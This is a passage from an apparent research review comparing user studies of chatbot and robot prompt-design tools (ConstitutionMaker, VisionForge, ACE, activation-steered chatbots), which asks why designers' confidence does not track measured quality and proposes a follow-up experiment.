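Still, participants may have believed in ConstitutionMaker because it let them type their own messages and choose what to comment on, so they kept much of the agency that VisionForge's participants missed. They also saw new replies as soon as they criticised one, which gave them some evidence that the rule was working. One participant said that a generated rule might be only half right but gave him something to build on.

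Seeing several replies also helped people notice what a single reply lacked. One participant told the holiday chatbot that she was travelling with two young children, then asked about hiking. Only one of the three replies mentioned that the hikes were good for children, and she turned this into a rule that the chatbot should use information the user had already given. When she moved to the reduced version, she missed the alternatives and said she sometimes didn't know what she was missing. Her opinion of it therefore depended partly on having used the full version first.

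### Better conversations without happier designers

Cao, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Conversational Design in HRI*, measured both designers' beliefs and the quality of what they made. Their tool, ACE, is for designing what a talking robot says. It works in four steps:

1. A voice assistant asks the designer about the robot's task, role and style, then drafts a prompt.
2. The designer talks to the robot.
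3. The designer highlights parts of the transcript, labels them "liked", "unnecessary" or "confusing", for example, and can add comments.
4. A language model turns the labels and comments into suggested changes and then into a new prompt. The designer can edit both.

The highlighting came from an early trial with two people who at first described a robot only in words like "good" and "helpful". Their comments became much more specific once they had marked up a printed transcript. One said it was important for the robot to express sympathy with a user who felt unwell.

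In the main experiment, 20 people designed a robot that would tell children aged four to six about space. Half used ACE and half used a plain prompt editor, with no time limit and a $30 prize for the best design. The researchers excluded one person for lack of engagement and contradictory answers. The ACE prompts were significantly clearer and contained more descriptive words, constraints and examples. But these measures came from guidelines for writing prompts, and the researchers had built recommended practices into ACE's language model, so the scores partly show that ACE worked as designed.

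A second experiment provides better evidence. Twenty new adults each had a five-minute conversation with an ACE robot and another with a plain-editor robot. They rated the conversations with ACE robots 4.19 out of 5 on average and the others 3.67, a significant difference. Fourteen of the 20 chose the ACE robot for the museum, but this could be chance. No children took part, so the ratings reflect what adults think would suit a child.

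The designers were no more satisfied or confident with ACE (p = .879), but with only 19 people, the data are compatible with a true difference of about one standard deviation in either direction.

Satisfaction ratings also can't show much improvement if most designers already give an ordinary prompt nearly full marks. While developing ACE, Cao and colleagues asked four people to rate their final prompts out of 100. Three gave 100 and the fourth gave 85. The researchers still changed the tool, partly because people didn't seem to read its suggestions carefully.

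### When the designer is also the user

People who design a chatbot for others have to guess how well it will serve those users. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied people who adjusted a chatbot for themselves and could judge every reply directly. The study used activation steering, which pushes a model's replies towards a preference, such as luxury or budget options, by changing the model's internal numbers as it writes. A single number controls how strong the push is.

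Fourteen people used four versions of a chatbot for tasks such as choosing gifts and finding restaurants. In one version, they could only describe their preferences in messages. In another, they could control the steering with a slider. In the third, they compared pairs of replies before the conversation, and their choices determined the setting. The last version adjusted itself according to how satisfied they seemed from their messages.

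Everyone had rated their preferences beforehand, so the researchers could check how well the replies matched them. They scored each reply by how closely it resembled Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap or expensive places. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and a person's favourite is the version they said they were most likely to use again.

| Version | Correlation with the person's preferences | Favourite of |
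| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages only | 0.11 | 0 people |
| Slider | 0.46 | 6 people |
| Comparing pairs beforehand | 0.59 | 3 people |
| Adjusting itself | 0.26 | 5 people |

Across the three steered versions, the correlation was 0.44. But people didn't rate any of these versions significantly higher for satisfaction or perceived control than the messages-only version. They did expect the steered versions to remember their preferences better.

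Only three people chose the version with the closest match as their favourite. This may be because getting good replies sometimes took effort. One participant's comparisons led to a setting for cheap gifts, so they had to keep asking for more expensive ones. The eventual replies count as a good match in the correlation, which doesn't measure the frustration of getting them.

Bo and colleagues describe the messages-only chatbot as a relatively weak baseline, so a better one might have matched people's preferences more closely. They also had only 14 participants, so they could have missed moderate differences in the ratings.

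Their interviews suggest another reason for the lack of a difference. Some people liked the control the slider gave them, while others preferred to describe what they wanted and let the chatbot work out the rest. An average can hide such a split. The VisionForge participants may also have been divided, with some relieved not to have to invent test questions and others unhappy about losing control.

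### Stopping when it seems good enough

People may also feel equally successful because they keep working until they are satisfied. The three robotics researchers whom Cao and colleagues interviewed before building ACE described working this way, finishing a design when the conversation felt "good enough". If everyone does this, a better tool may lead to a better chatbot or save time without making people more satisfied at the end. The four studies fit this explanation fairly well:

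| Study | When people stopped | Effect on their ratings | Independent measure of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisionForge | When they felt finished, within 15 minutes | No significant difference in confidence | Better at avoiding the forbidden behaviour |
| ACE | When they felt finished | No significant difference in satisfaction and confidence | Better conversations, as rated by new people |
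| Steerable Chatbots | When satisfied with the replies, or after about five minutes | No significant difference in satisfaction or control | Closer to people's stated preferences |
| ConstitutionMaker | After 20 minutes | Higher for guiding the chatbot effectively | None |

Only ConstitutionMaker's participants worked for a fixed time, and only they gave the new tool clearly higher ratings for success. But they also answered a different question, rating how well each tool helped them write rules, and they did so after using both tools. VisionForge's participants rated each chatbot as soon as they had finished it, and ACE's designers used only one tool.

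In the VisionForge study, people typically used most of their 15 minutes with VisionForge, so some may have reached the time limit before they were satisfied. That would have lowered their ratings and could have hidden a benefit.

Comparing the studies narrows down the other explanations. Neither ACE nor the steerable chatbots used simulated users, so fast-moving simulated conversations and doubts about their coverage can't explain those results. A loss of agency can't explain ACE's result either, because its designers talked to the robot themselves and still weren't more satisfied than those with a plain editor. All three could still explain VisionForge's result. Having something to compare with isn't enough for people to tell that they succeeded, since Bo and colleagues' participants used all four versions.

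### The influence of expectations

What people expect from a system can also affect how they rate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 162 people one of six language models and varying the description. A third of the participants read an accurate description, and the others read that their model was either more advanced or less advanced than it was. All of them then used their model to produce an image, a job-related message and some funny acronyms.

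People who had read an inflated description of their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unfavourable one. The gap narrowed after they had used the models but didn't close. GPT-5's scores for the quality of their work depended on the model they actually used, not on the description.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted changes in people's impressions. The quality of the work had almost no relationship with these changes, with regression coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on the two measures of impressions. The coefficients were 0.47 and 0.50 for whether the model had met people's expectations, and 0.47 and 0.36 for how much more confident they had become in working with it. These are associations between opinions from the same people, so they don't prove that meeting expectations improved impressions.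 Someone who enjoyed the session might have given higher ratings throughout.

If designers rate chatbots in the same way, a better prompt won't necessarily make them feel more successful. Park and colleagues presented both editors as versions of VisionForge, but people may still have expected more, or less, from automatic rewriting than from their own. They were surprised that it worked, which suggests they expected less. In that case, we would expect higher ratings for VisionForge, based on Morabito and colleagues' results. Expectations alone therefore don't explain the lack of a difference in ratings very well.

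### A study that could separate the explanations

A general confidence rating is hard to compare with an avoidance score. Researchers could instead ask each designer to predict how many of 20 conversations with new people will contain the forbidden behaviour, and then run those conversations. The difference between the predicted and actual counts would show how overconfident or underconfident the designer was. For example, a designer who predicts two failures when there are nine is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

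Designers should predict their chatbot's performance three times: after the first draft, after watching or typing the test conversations, and after the last rewrite. If seeing more failures makes people more cautious, VisionForge users' second predictions should be more pessimistic than their first. The final prediction would show whether the rewriting restored their confidence, and comparing it with the chatbot's actual performance would show whether that confidence was justified.

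The researchers would also have to vary the possible causes one at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to expect if it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of agency | Let one group type the test messages and show another group the same conversations | The group that types is more confident |
| Text that appears too fast | Show some people the simulated conversations at reading speed | They are more confident, or their predictions are more accurate |
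| Doubts about coverage | Show some people a list of the topics covered so far | Their confidence changes with the length of the list |
| Too few visible failures | Show plain-editor users some conversations in which their own chatbot fails | They predict more failures |
| Stopping when satisfied | Have everyone work for the same length of time | A difference in confidence appears between the tools |
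| Expectations | Describe the same tool as experimental to some people and well tested to others | Confidence follows the description |

The comparison of agency requires both groups to see the same messages and replies. Otherwise, people who type their own tests may be more confident only because they find fewer failures, as seems to have happened to some participants who used the plain editor.

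The sample would also need to be larger. Under the assumptions used earlier, a study in which everyone tries both tools would need more than 70 people for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in confidence. Comparing separate groups would take many more.

Another useful experiment would test whether people simply lack evidence that a rewrite has helped. VisionForge could run the old and new prompts with the same simulated users and show the designer both failure rates. In some cases, the researchers could secretly leave the prompt unchanged. If designers became more confident only when the failure rate fell, they would be responding to the evidence. If they became just as confident when the prompt was unchanged, they would be reassured by the belief that it had been rewritten.
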